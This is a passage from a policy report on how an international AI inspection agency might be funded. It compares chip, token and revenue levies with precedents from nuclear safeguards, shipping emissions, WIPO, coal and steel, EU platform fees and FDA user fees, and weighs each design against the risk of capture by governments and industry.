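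Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved, so for now the tax would depend on the most intrusive kind of audit. An AI company can divide the same text into more or fewer tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model or generate reasoning that the auditor cannot see. Sometimes the cloud company and the AI company are the same firm, which would then be auditing itself. Companies that run open models on their own hardware would have no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding them through an international register of advanced chips, so a token tax would still need much of the same administrative system as a chip levy.

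Profit would be a poor base for a levy for now because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no US federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Revenue looks simpler to tax than compute because companies already keep accounts, but someone would have to decide which revenue comes from AI. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs without raising the price, it could plausibly say that none of the subscription is AI revenue, while a tax official could plausibly say that half of it is, and counting chips would not settle the dispute.

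Economists have objected to the tax bases that suit an inspectorate best. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, favour taxes on AI services that people consume but oppose taxes on computing hardware, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) takes a similar view of hardware. Both are responding to proposals for taxes large enough to replace lost wage-tax revenue. But a 0.1 per cent levy on an Nvidia H100 chip would be about $31 at 2025 prices, too little to change what anyone builds.

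### Who has proposed taxing AI

Nearly all the AI tax proposals of 2026 would send the money to national governments. Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI, covering data centres, chips, data, companies and automation, and assigns each to a local, state or federal authority in the United States.

In August, three Democrats in the US House of Representatives, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, proposed the most detailed bill to tax AI tokens and revenue. Major AI companies would pay either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. A company would therefore pay the token tax if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its taxable revenue. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund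 jobs*). Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that he chose two measures to stop companies from gaming the tax by changing their definitions.

Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" shows how hard it is to define what a levy would tax. An early version did not specify the tax, according to the Tax Foundation. By September Kelly had a bill that would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) notes that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Kilobytes measure the amount of data, but the power of an AI system depends largely on how many operations its chips perform.

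Among other senators, Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and changes to the tax treatment of data centres, Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, and Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would be willing to pay a 10 per cent token tax. These were all still proposals when Osmonbekov surveyed them in September. Governments elsewhere have also looked for ways to tax AI but struggled to define what they would tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

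Few people have suggested using the money for oversight. One academic paper, whose abstract appears on TaxProf Blog, includes paying for regulators among the purposes of an AI tax. The UN Secretary-General suggested that technology platforms might donate to an international fund, but that fund would pay for wider access to AI rather than oversight.

An agency would need a much lower rate than these bills propose. A government that collected 3 per cent of AI revenue could pass a thirtieth of the proceeds to an agency, the equivalent of a 0.1 per cent levy. The government would still have to explain to voters why money it had promised to displaced workers was going abroad.

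### What a levy would raise

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If sales continued at that pace for a year, the data centre part would come to:

$115.8 billion × 0.93 × 4 = $431 billion

A 0.1 per cent levy would raise $431 million, slightly more than the IAEA's regular budget in 2022. Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, so a year's levy would cost it less than one day's profit, even if it passed none of it on to customers.

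The table shows what each kind of charge would have to be to pay for the $400 million agency used in the earlier examples.

| What companies would pay for | Size of the base | Charge needed to raise $400 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data centre sales | $431 billion a year | 0.093% |
| AI data centre capacity | 13.8 gigawatts in 2024 | $29 per kilowatt |
| Training | Each $10 billion spent a year | 4% |
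| AI services | Each $100 billion of revenue a year | 0.4% |
| Audits | About 45 companies | $8.9 million per company |

The capacity figure comes from the climate study discussed earlier. At $29 per kilowatt, the levy on the 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would be $145 million a year, a large share for one site. The rate needed would be lower in practice because companies have built many more data centres since 2024.

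Total AI revenue depends on which sales count as AI, so it is easier to start from the agency's budget and calculate the sales needed to fund it. At the 3 per cent starting rate in the Casar bill, a levy on $13.3 billion of sales would pay for the agency. At 0.1 per cent, AI companies would have to sell $400 billion of services, nearly as much as Nvidia's yearly data centre sales.

Any of these bases could change quickly. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, so the same rate would have raised about half as much a year earlier. An agency cannot train twice as many inspectors in twelve months. It would also lose $200 million if chip sales halved, so it would need to save much of the income from good years.

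Curl's audit fee of $200,000 for each of 45 companies would raise $9 million, a little over 2 per cent of the agency's budget. The audits themselves would use up much of that, leaving little for inspections of chip factories or data centres. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. If each of the 45 companies paid that much for its audit, the total would be $99 million, a quarter of the budget. Member states would also have to pass laws requiring the audits.

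### The proposed charge on nuclear electricity

The closest precedent for a computing levy is an old idea to fund the IAEA through a charge on nuclear power. John Carlson calculated that a charge of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised $360 million in 2014. Findlay discusses the idea along with other ways to make the users of nuclear technology pay, such as a surcharge on uranium exports, and raises several objections.

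The same rate of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised only $18 million for an AI agency, even if the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centres had run without interruption for a year. The agency would need a rate of about 0.33 cents, 22 times as high, though the charge would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

Findlay's main objection is that electricity output is a poor measure of who benefits from the IAEA. Australia has no nuclear power plants but exports uranium, and relies on inspectors to assure the public that none of it ends up in weapons. Italy has no plants either but imports nuclear electricity from France. A levy on computing power would have the same problem. The Netherlands, which sells the machines that print advanced chips, could profit from a well-supervised industry while owing little. The objection is weaker if the levy is meant to cover inspection costs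 rather than to charge countries according to how much they benefit, because AI inspectors' workload would follow chips more closely than nuclear inspectors' workload follows electricity.

Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Under the proposed charge it would have owed nothing, even though the IAEA was still inspecting the reactors and helping Japan recover. A levy on chip sales, training or tokens would have the same problem, because a shutdown after an accident would cut the agency's income just when it had the most to investigate. A levy on installed capacity would still raise money during a shutdown, because the chips would still be there.

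Findlay also considers limiting the charge to the cost of nuclear safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states would then largely escape it, because they accept inspections only voluntarily. Japan and South Korea would have paid extra, but China, which was building reactors faster than any other country, would not. He suggests a formula based on the number and size of a country's nuclear facilities, whether or not it is a nuclear-weapon state. A similar gap could make an AI levy unworkable, because exempting the United States and China would remove most of the world's AI computing power from the base.

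His last objection is political. Most governments think they already pay too much to the IAEA, and developing countries might see the charge as a rich-world tax on modern technology. He expects industry to resist too, as it did Jacques Chirac's proposed tax on airline tickets, which he says "sank without a trace". In fact, France adopted that tax in 2006, and ticket charges have helped to fund Unitaid, the health programme mentioned earlier. The airline case suggests that a few governments can start a levy at home and give the proceeds to an international body without waiting for the rest.

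Thomas Shea, a safeguards specialist, proposed a simpler charge. The IAEA would estimate the cost of inspecting a new nuclear facility, and the construction company would include it in the price. The same approach could work for data centres. Setting aside $10 million for inspections would add less than 0.1 per cent to the $13 billion hardware bill for the planned data centre near Atlanta. But the charge would cover only new sites, so an agency would need another source of money for existing ones.

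### Who would collect the money?

The easiest method is for national tax authorities to collect the levy and pass it on, because they can already demand accounts and punish companies that do not pay. But a government could keep the money, which may be even more tempting than withholding dues because it would gain revenue as well as leverage. In the United States, the money would go into the Treasury, and Congress would have to pass a law allowing its payment to the agency.

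A chip levy paid by sellers in their home country would make this dependence extreme, because Nvidia is American and nearly all the agency's levy income would pass through the US government. If data centre owners paid instead, in the country where the chips are installed, the American share would fall to about 72 per cent by Epoch's estimate, the same as under dues based on computing power.

Irwin and colleagues propose collecting a token tax where customers use AI, so that countries without AI companies also receive revenue. This would also benefit an agency by spreading the power to withhold money across many treasuries. However, tokens are the hardest of the five bases to audit. A chip levy would have fairly reliable accounts, but one government could stop almost all the money.

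Companies could instead pay the agency directly. A treaty would have to oblige them to pay, give the agency access to their records and require national courts or regulators to act against companies that refused. Few states have granted an international body such powers. Even with these powers in place, a hostile government could stop enforcing the charge at home or forbid its companies to pay. An agency that licensed training runs might have some power of its own, because it could refuse a licence until the developer paid.

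### The charge on shipping emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has come close to creating a global charge that companies would pay directly. In April 2025 its members approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework", which would limit the greenhouse gases ships emit per unit of energy they use. A ship over its limit could use credits from cleaner ships or buy "remedial units" by paying into a Net-Zero Fund, according to the IMO.

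Remedial units would cost $100 or $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on how far the ship was over the limit. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* puts the expected income at $11 billion to $13 billion a year. The money would reward ships that used the cleanest fuels and help developing countries reduce shipping emissions. It was not meant to replace members' dues to the IMO.

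Negotiators had already given up most of the possible revenue. Island nations had asked for a flat charge on all shipping emissions. *From Compromise to Consequence* estimates that a charge of $100 per tonne would have raised $40 billion to $60 billion a year, roughly four times as much as the compromise.

The enforcement method was the most useful part for anyone designing an AI levy. Bhatt explains in *US renews threat against IMO states backing Net-Zero Framework* that countries that accepted the rules could enforce them against any ship entering their ports, including ships from countries that had rejected them. A shipowner therefore could not escape the rules by registering a vessel elsewhere. The AI equivalent would be to let companies sell to customers in member countries only if they had paid the levy.

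The United States had left the talks before members approved the draft. In August 2025 four cabinet secretaries issued a statement against it, published by the US Department of Energy (2025). On 10 October, days before the adoption vote, the United States threatened sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported the draft. The American statement called the charge a carbon tax imposed by an "unaccountable UN organization", according to Biofuels Digest's *US threatens sanctions and port restrictions ahead of IMO carbon vote* (2025).

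Adopting the framework needed the support of two-thirds of the countries that had joined the relevant treaty. Members instead approved a Saudi motion to postpone the vote for a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* describes the delay as the IMO bowing to US opposition, but American pressure was probably not the only reason, since Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own objections.

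Members met in London and postponed the decision for a second time on 4 December 2026. Most countries still backed the main design, including the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's head, argued that forcing a decision would damage the unity members needed to write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). The United States now proposes a voluntary reward scheme. Talks will resume in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply with any new rules until 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

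The outline for the next round of talks is also weaker. One option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let companies invest in emissions projects instead of paying into the fund. Companies could earn a return on those investments and so might profit from missing their targets, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). AI companies could easily ask for something similar, such as a credit against the levy for money they spend on their own safety research. That spending might produce useful research but would not fund inspectors.

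The United States delayed the shipping charge by threatening other governments before they could adopt it, without having to withhold any dues. A levy that bypassed national treasuries would therefore still need political support to start. An AI levy would probably meet stronger American resistance, because it would fall mainly on American companies. The United States has threatened tariffs against European countries over their digital services taxes, which fall largely on American technology firms.

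Irwin and colleagues think a coalition could go ahead anyway, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. If chip purchases are distributed across countries in the same way as computing power in Epoch's estimates, buyers outside the United States and China account for about 18 per cent of the market, or $78 billion of Nvidia's yearly data centre sales. A 0.1 per cent levy on those purchases would raise $78 million, and a $400 million budget would require a levy of about 0.52 per cent. The coalition could therefore afford an agency, but the agency would have no right to enter the American and Chinese data centres that most needed inspecting.

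## Does income from industry make an agency independent?

An AI agency funded by an industry levy would not have to wait for Washington or Beijing to pay their dues, but it would depend on the companies it inspects. The experience of several public bodies already funded this way suggests that industry money protects an agency fairly well from any single government. The agency's protection from industry depends on who sets the levy and what happens to its income when it tells a company to stop.

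| Body | What companies pay for | Share of income | Who sets the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Filing patents, trade marks and designs | 96% | Member states |
| European Coal and Steel Community | Producing coal and steel | Main source | Its executive, up to a treaty ceiling |
| EU supervision of large online platforms | Being supervised | 92% of enforcement costs in 2025 | The European Commission, from its own cost estimates |
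| US Food and Drug Administration | Drug reviews and other services | About half | Congress, after talks between the agency and industry |

### Patent fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, lets inventors seek patents in many countries through a single application. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million Swiss francs over two years. Patent application fees make up 76 per cent of that, and other filing fees bring the share to 96 per cent. Member states owe only 35.2 million francs in dues.

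If every member refused to pay for two years, WIPO could cover the loss by cutting its spending by about 4 per cent, whereas a similar boycott would close the IAEA. In 2017 WIPO proposed reducing members' dues by 10 per cent to help governments with tight budgets, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017). The cut would also have reduced what little financial leverage those governments had. Dues are now higher than the figure WIPO proposed, so the cut either was not adopted or did not last.

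Members still control what WIPO may spend, and they set its filing fees. WIPO expected its income to rise by 10.4 per cent in 2018 and 2019, but its head limited the growth in spending to 2.7 per cent, partly because of members' earlier concerns (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). WIPO had not raised its fees for four two-year budgets.

It is harder to tell whether members watch the details as closely as they would if they were paying. WIPO records that members asked for changes to the 2026/27 draft, but these included moving three performance indicators and adding a sentence about evaluation. Izquierdo, a lawyer at American University, criticises WIPO for replacing a budget of 31 programmes with a broader one, and says members left disputes about transparency unresolved. Broad budget lines make it harder to cut a single activity. But members of agencies funded by dues also leave disputes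 unresolved, so fee income may not be the cause.

WIPO now depends on the market for patents. By 2018 it was looking for other sources of income (New 2018, *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT*). In its latest budget, WIPO expects income to fall by 2.8 per cent and spending to rise by 3.2 per cent.

WIPO also has a financial interest in more patent applications. The same budget includes 56.4 million francs for wider and more effective use of WIPO's systems and services, which is more than members pay in dues. This is fairly harmless, because WIPO's job is to promote intellectual property. An AI agency with a financial interest in more training runs would have a conflict of interest if its job was to prevent some of them.

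### A levy on coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community had more financial freedom because its executive, the High Authority, both set and collected its charge on producers. Six governments created the Community in the Treaty of Paris (1951) to run a common market in coal and steel. Articles 49 and 50 let the High Authority charge producers a percentage of the average value of their output. It needed the approval of two-thirds of the member governments to charge more than 1 per cent, and it could impose a surcharge of up to 5 per cent for each quarter a company's payment was late.

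The High Authority began collecting the levy in 1953 and raised it to 0.9 per cent that year. By the end of the decade it had cut the rate to 0.35 per cent, so financial independence did not lead it to charge as much as the treaty allowed.

The income also did not make the High Authority fully independent of the governments. When unsold coal piled up in the late 1950s, it asked them to let it impose production quotas and restrict imports, and they refused in 1959. They could not easily cut off its money, but it still needed their consent to use its strongest powers.

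The request is evidence about growth incentives, because the High Authority was asking to limit the output it taxed. In 1980 the European Commission, which had taken over its powers, did impose compulsory quotas on steel. An agency can therefore act against its source of income. But the quotas were meant to support prices, and many producers wanted them. The levy was also well below its ceiling, so a higher rate could have made up for lost production. By contrast, an AI agency that stopped a training run for safety reasons would rarely have the developer's support.

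### The EU's fee on large platforms

The fee the EU charges large online platforms and search engines may be a better model for an AI agency because it is based on the cost of supervision, not the industry's revenue. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the Commission estimates the next year's costs and divides them among these services according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. If the cap reduces one company's bill, the others make up the difference.

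In 2025 the European Commission charged companies €54.8 million, and all of them paid by the 31 December deadline, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The UN ended the year with record arrears. Companies have a stronger reason than UN members to pay on time, because only companies owe interest on late payments, at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's rate.

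The Commission returns money it does not need. Its supervision in 2025 cost €15.7 million less than forecast, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) puts the cost for 2027 at €58.5 million and deducts the surplus, which leaves €42.9 million for companies to pay in 2026. Unlike the UN's old rule on unspent money, this method refunds only money that payers have supplied.

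The fee has not made the Commission obviously lenient. By the end of 2025 it had opened 19 formal proceedings under the law, and that December it fined the social network X €120 million, more than twice the year's total fees. These cases do not show which investigations it decided against, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies had captured their supervisor by funding it.

Companies have challenged the fee in court instead. The Commission had relied on estimates from two data firms to count users, because the platforms' own figures were hard to compare. It had set out this method only in an attachment to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (September 2025), the EU's General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method, but ruled that the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation to which the European Parliament and member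 governments can object.

According to *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court annulled the 2023 bills for Meta and TikTok but found no fault with their duty to pay. It kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the method.

In January, MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission had appealed. Both appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026, so the 12 months had not started to run. By then, eleven cases about the fee were open, including challenges by Amazon, Google and Zalando. In February the Commission had made the new counting method a lower priority, according to *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026).

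The sums are small for such companies. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Meta and TikTok also complained that the cap exempts rivals with many users but no profit, as Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports.

That complaint is particularly relevant to AI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The stricter rules apply from the end of December, so its first full fee would be due in 2027. If OpenAI still has no profit, its fee will be capped at zero and other companies will pay for supervising ChatGPT. If an AI agency copied the cap, competitors could end up paying for its inspections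 of some of the most advanced developers.

### Drug reviews and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It has charged them for reviewing drugs since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up the agency's decisions. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, puts the fee for an application with clinical data at $4.3 million for the 2025 fiscal year. About half of the FDA's budget now comes from its various fees.

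The fees did speed up approvals. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. BIO (2026), a biotechnology lobby, credits the fees with largely ending the delay in bringing new medicines to American patients.

The companies also gained a regular chance to negotiate with their regulator. Before each five-year renewal of the fees, the FDA and industry agree on performance goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The public can comment on the agreement, but only industry would pay for it. RAPS reported that in February 2026 industry representatives questioned a rise in the FDA's payroll spending, and that they later supported an agreement that reserves some fee money for hiring and keeping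 reviewers. If Congress does not renew the law by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the drug fees.

Critics worried that this arrangement would make the FDA approve drugs too quickly. The agency had promised to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found in a 2008 study that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later.

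The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted he had left out four or five black-box warnings, the most serious safety warnings on American drug labels, but said the FDA's records had missed others. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, showed severe problems with 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages amount to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

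*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the approval dates of 1,034 drugs and found that the deadlines clearly affected timing. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month.

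The safety analysis covered 337 drugs. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. There was no significant difference in how often companies stopped selling particular dosage forms.

Reviewers may have left the most difficult drugs until last, and those drugs might have caused problems however long the review took. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with others approved at the same stage of review before there were deadlines, and still found a difference. This makes it more likely that the deadlines caused some of the harm, but does not prove it. They also accept that patients might gain more from earlier treatment than they lose from extra safety problems.

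The study is better evidence against linking fees to deadlines than against fees themselves. A company pays for a review whether or not the FDA approves its drug. But the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets, and a late decision is easier to notice than a careless one. An AI agency that promised developers a safety review within 90 days in return for a fee could face the same pressure to rush, even if no company asked for a favour.

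Congress's annual spending law sets both the amount of public money the FDA receives and the fees it may collect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* describes how the fees also depend on minimum levels of public funding, known as triggers. These rules make it harder to replace taxpayers' money with industry's, though recent budget proposals would increase industry's share, according to the National Law Review.

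### When the agency stops a training run

Unlike the FDA, which can reject a drug without shrinking the pharmaceutical industry, an AI agency might have to shrink the AI industry, or at least the part that trains the largest models. An agency that inspects a growing industry gets more income as its work increases. But if its task is to halt development, as under the MIRI agreement, success would eliminate the income from a levy on training.

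Suppose that developers spend $10 billion a year on training and pay a 4 per cent levy, which funds the whole of a $400 million agency. Inspectors conclude that one company's planned $2 billion training run is too dangerous, and the agency stops it before it starts. If the company does not spend the money on another run, the levy now raises:

0.04 × ($10 billion − $2 billion) = $320 million

The agency has lost $80 million, a fifth of its budget and enough to employ 400 people at $200,000 each. Those 400 might include the inspectors who found the danger. Every manager at the agency can calculate this loss before the decision.

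| Funding rule | Income after the halt | Who covers the $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4% levy on training | $320 million | The agency, through cuts |
| Fixed budget, divided by training spending | $400 million | Other developers, whose rate rises to 5% |
| Fixed budget, with a 4.5% ceiling on the rate | $360 million | Other developers and the agency, half each |
| Charge on installed chips | $400 million | Nobody, because the halted company still pays |

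Under a fixed budget like the EU's, the agency would still receive $400 million if training spending doubled, because the rate would fall to 2 per cent. After the halt, a developer that spends $3 billion on training would owe $150 million instead of $120 million. It might complain about paying more because of its rival's dangerous project, although the delay to that rival could be worth far more to it than the extra $30 million.

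Returning the surplus would stop the agency from building up large reserves during a boom. But it would also give companies a small incentive to keep the agency understaffed, because any money it did not spend on inspectors would reduce their next bill. In the EU, slow hiring helped produce a refund worth more than a quarter of the forecast cost. Companies could lobby for similar delays, though they did not cause that one.

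Letting member states set the rate would give them some control over the agency's size. It would also bring back the risk of capture by governments, since those with large AI companies could vote for a low rate to favour those companies. The coal and steel treaty compromised by letting the executive set the rate up to a ceiling. In the AI example, a ceiling of 4.5 per cent would protect developers from a sudden increase, but the agency would still lose $40 million if it stopped the run.

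A charge on installed chips does best in this example. It would still raise money during a temporary ban on all large training runs, when fees on training would raise nothing even if the agency's budget were fixed. It would work less well in a permanent halt. Old chips would wear out and companies would have little reason to replace them, so the charge on each remaining chip would have to rise. If the treaty required owners to destroy their chips, the charge would eventually raise nothing. An agency whose purpose is to end an activity cannot fund itself from that activity indefinitely, so governments would have to take over the cost.

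### Can members still cut the budget?

The other danger is that members lose their power to restrain the agency. In the earlier hypothetical example, two-thirds of the members froze the inspectors' travel money after a breach of the treaty. If companies had paid a levy directly to the agency, and the treaty had let it spend whatever it collected, the members could not have frozen the money and would have needed another penalty, such as dismissing the director.

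WIPO's arrangement avoids much of this problem because WIPO needs its members' approval to spend the money it has. Members acting together can refuse that approval, but a single government can barely affect WIPO by withholding its dues. This is a better financial check than one large payer's threat to withhold money.

Under WIPO's treaties, if members cannot agree on a budget, the previous one continues until they adopt a new one. A similar rule would prevent one government from closing an AI agency by blocking its budget, but it would also let an agency that had broken the rules keep spending at the old level while members argued. Without such a rule, a levy would offer less protection than it seems to, because the agency could collect money without having the authority to spend it.

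Savings create a similar problem. If an AI agency could save $200 million during a boom and spend it without approval, it could keep operating through a six-month freeze on its $400 million annual budget. Members would need to control spending from savings as well as from the year's income.

Legislators have another kind of control over the FDA, because its power to collect drug fees expires unless they renew it. A similar expiry date would force an AI agency to justify its income every few years. But renewal might need the consent of dozens of governments, rather than one legislature as with the FDA. If renewal required consensus, a single state could end the levy by refusing, which would give it more power over the agency than the largest payer has over the UN.

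## Which funding rules would keep a check on the agency and limit capture?

The founders of an AI agency would want members to be able to stop it if it broke the treaty, and would want the agency to be able to publish a finding that its largest payer disliked. No single funding rule achieves both. Each rule below blocks one way a payer can apply pressure and leaves others open, so a treaty would need several. The examples use the same $400 million agency as before, with dues on the UN scale.

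| Rule | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets lasting several years | A yearly chance to block the budget | Withholding after approval | Legislatures that vote money annually |
| Approval by a majority of states and of payers | One state blocking everyone, or small payers outvoting large ones | Withholding after the vote | States that gain from equal votes or from consensus |
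| A core budget without gifts | Threats to stop paying for inspections with gifts | Withholding of dues | Governments that want low dues |
| Limits on donors and their conditions | One donor's control of a project | Refusal to fund unwelcome work | Large donors and the managers they support |
| No company money for core work | Favours from inspected companies | Pressure through companies' home governments | Companies, and members hoping for free computing power |
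| A cash reserve | A sudden shutdown | Non-payment that lasts for years | Finance ministries |
| Automatic penalties for non-payers | Delay at no cost | Payers that care more about their demand than their vote | Large payers and states in financial trouble |
| A joint freeze of one programme after an audit | The excuse for withholding alone | Abuses that auditors cannot see | Large payers, which would lose a private weapon |

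### Approving the budget

The IAEA plans its programme two years at a time, but its members approve its budget each year. In 2016, Findlay urged members to ratify an amendment to the agency's statute that would allow two-year budgets. The amendment was still on the agenda of the annual conference in 2025, according to the IAEA's *General Conference Documents*. An AI agency's treaty should probably provide for multi-year budgets from the start, because adding them later could take decades.

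Longer budget periods would appeal to poorer members. In February 2026 the G77 (2026) told the IAEA that the 2026–27 budget was smaller than the group considered necessary, and asked for "sufficient, assured and predictable resources" for technical aid. But a budget only sets what members owe. The United States could vote for a three-year budget and pay nothing in the second year, because Congress appropriates the money each year.

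Members also need a rule for what happens when they cannot agree on a budget. If the old budget continues, as at WIPO, a state that wants a smaller agency can block every new budget and let inflation erode the old one. The treaty could prevent this by raising the continuing budget in line with prices. Governments that favour zero nominal growth would dislike that, since they would have to win a vote for the real-terms cuts that inflation now makes without one.

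Large payers object mainly to having only one vote each. Schaefer (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US House of Representatives that the UN charges the United States more than it charges 184 other countries combined, counting peacekeeping. The double majority mentioned earlier would address this objection by requiring the support of more than half of the members, who must together pay more than half of the dues.

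If the second threshold were a majority of the dues, the United States, China and Japan, which together owe 48.9 per cent on the UN scale, could not defeat a budget that every other member supported. If it were two-thirds, the United States and China could block any budget by themselves. Developing countries refused votes in proportion to dues in the 1980s and would probably resist either version. Members should also limit the payers' vote to the size of the budget, because extending it to findings or appointments would give the largest payers the influence that the other rules try to limit.

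### Core work without gifts

Curl's principle that core work should survive the loss of every gift depends on what members count as core. Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, identifies setting standards and judging whether states keep their obligations as particularly vulnerable to donor influence. An AI inspectorate would mostly do these two things, so dues would have to pay for choosing sites, analysing data and drafting findings, as well as for inspectors' salaries, which the IAEA already keeps independent of gifts.

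Some UN offices that judge states depend largely on voluntary contributions. These supplied 63 per cent of the UN human rights office's $179 million budget in 2019. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 per cent of the budget of the UN's counter-terrorism office, and commentators have suggested that this explains why the office is reluctant to confront abuses by governments fighting terrorism. The funding is suggestive evidence at best, since the office might have avoided the subject anyway.

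A 2016 case shows capture more plainly than anything in the American or IAEA record, because the official who changed a finding said that money was the reason. The UN had listed a Saudi-led coalition among the forces committing grave violations against children in Yemen. According to Daugirdas, Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counter-terrorism and humanitarian programmes unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition. Ban removed it, then told reporters that keeping it on the list could have cost UN programmes their funding and left millions of other children worse off.

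Paying for the list entirely from dues would not have protected Ban, because Saudi Arabia threatened the funding of unrelated programmes. An AI agency that inspected data centres and also supplied computing power to poor countries would face the same danger. A donor could leave the inspectors' budget alone and threaten to stop funding AI access for hospitals in Malawi. The founders could reduce this risk by putting aid in a separate body with its own head, so that the person who signs inspection findings never has to raise money for aid. Developing countries would have good reason to object, because the link between aid and inspections at the IAEA has helped them get more aid.

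### Daugirdas's rules for gifts

Curl credits Daugirdas with recommending a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on any one donor's share, and a list of acceptable conditions. But Daugirdas offers the first two as options rather than recommendations, and she suggests a list of prohibited conditions, not acceptable ones. She thinks it is too early to propose exact amendments to agencies' financial rules, because agencies disclose so little about how they handle gifts now.

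Curl's version of the list, which sets out permitted conditions, would suit an inspectorate better because the agency would have to refuse any new condition until members added it. If the treaty listed only forbidden conditions, a donor could invent one that nobody had thought to forbid. In Curl's example, an agency might accept money reserved for vaccines but not money reserved for coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's own country. An AI agency could accept a gift for software that analyses chip records, but refuse one that required it to buy the software from the donor's companies.

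Some donors have made gifts to the World Health Organization (WHO) on condition that it hire their own nationals for the project, and others have tried to stop it from spending the money in countries under their sanctions. WHO's lawyers screen agreements for conditions like these, but they work without a written list.

A cap on each donor's share limits capture more than a minimum number of donors does. Suppose a project costs $20 million and needs at least four donors. Without a cap, one government could give $19.7 million and three of its allies could give $100,000 each. A 25 per cent cap would make the four split the cost equally, although four close allies might still want the same thing.

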